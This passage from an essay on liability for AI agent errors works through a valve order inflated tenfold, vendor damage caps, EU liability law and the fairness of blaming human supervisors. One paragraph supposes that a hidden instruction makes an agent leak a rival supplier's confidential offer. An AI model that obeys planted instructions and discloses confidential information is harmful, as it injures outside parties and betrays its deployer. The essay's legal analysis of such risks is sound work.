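Deployer liability works best for the supplier, which knows who ordered the valves and does not need to find out which program added the zero. It is harder on the company that deployed the agent if someone else is at fault. According to an insurance industry report cited by Goryachev, standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the company pays its vendor €1,000 a month under such a contract, it can recover at most €12,000 of the €42,480, even if the vendor admits the mistake. A large customer might negotiate a higher cap, but a small manufacturer probably could not.

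Making developers liable would encourage safer models, but a model developer knows nothing about the factory's request or the shared account. If it had to pay for every wrong order, it might forbid such uses or charge much more for them, and deployers would have less reason to maintain their own checks. A liability rule about harm to third parties also might not cover the valve company's own loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so a company could not use it to recover the cost of surplus valves.

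Sharing liability according to each party's control fits the facts of the valve order best, but it is the hardest approach to apply. It requires evidence of what each party did, and the parties themselves hold much of that evidence. Automatic methods for finding the faulty step are still unreliable. A supplier that had to sue the model developer, the vendor and the company separately might give up before any of them paid.

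A combination would avoid some of these problems. The supplier could claim the full amount from the deployer, which could then recover a share from the vendor or the model developer according to what each controlled. This would keep Schneier's protection for outsiders without leaving the whole loss with the deployer. This approach would need limits on how far contracts can cap the deployer's claim, or the vendor in this example would still pay no more than €12,000.

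Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent harms outsiders. Suppose the valve company used a strong model and well-tested controls, but a hidden instruction still made the agent leak a rival supplier's confidential offer. The rival would suffer a loss, though perhaps nobody was negligent. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as a sign of poor safeguards. A company that had recorded its tests and the reasons for its limits would be better placed to defend itself.

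### Whether the supervisor can fairly take the blame

The buyer who approved the 4,000 valves is not necessarily the only one responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Whether the blame is fair depends on the conditions of the approval. If the screen showed "factory request: 400; order: 4,000" and the buyer had four minutes and was free to refuse, the company can reasonably hold the buyer responsible. If the screen showed only a supplier's name and a button, the buyer could not have found the error without looking up the request. If orders arrived faster than the buyers could properly review them, some careless approvals or long delays were inevitable, and whoever set the staffing made that choice.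 Even with time and information, people miss many errors. A company that knows this cannot reasonably rely on one buyer's attention as its only protection against a €42,480 mistake.

The question of who answers for an agent's actions becomes more pressing as each person runs more agents. Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, profiles the Kiro team at AWS, where agents have shifted engineers' attention towards planning and design. If one engineer ran 50 agents, as in the title, an eight-hour day would leave less than ten minutes for each. The engineer could answer for the plan and the agents' limits, but hardly for every action.

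Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes a fairer division of work on another Kiro team. After an alarm at 2:33 one morning, an agent investigated for 13 and a half minutes and wrote a brief containing its diagnosis, the evidence, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended action. The on-call engineer read the brief and decided what to do. Reading accounts for 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, so few of its actions need approval. The engineer still depends on the brief being accurate. The account also comes from a team whose company sells the product.

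Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of cutting staff, pushing those who remained to use AI tools and then blaming them for poor supervision. Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October 2025 and January 2026, and management had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro. In a note to staff about the retail incidents, a senior vice president acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. Neither side has described how much time or information the engineer in the December case had, so none of this shows that the engineer lacked either. But "user error" is an incomplete answer, since management decided the staffing, the targets and the safeguards. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that by November 2026 Amazon had revised its guidelines for software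 engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much engineers use AI.

Similarly, Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes deployers responsible for giving supervisors competence, authority and support, though only for high-risk systems. The valve company could adopt the same standard voluntarily. A buyer with too many orders to read should be able to pause the agent without a manager's permission. A buyer who had that power but kept approving unread orders would share the blame.
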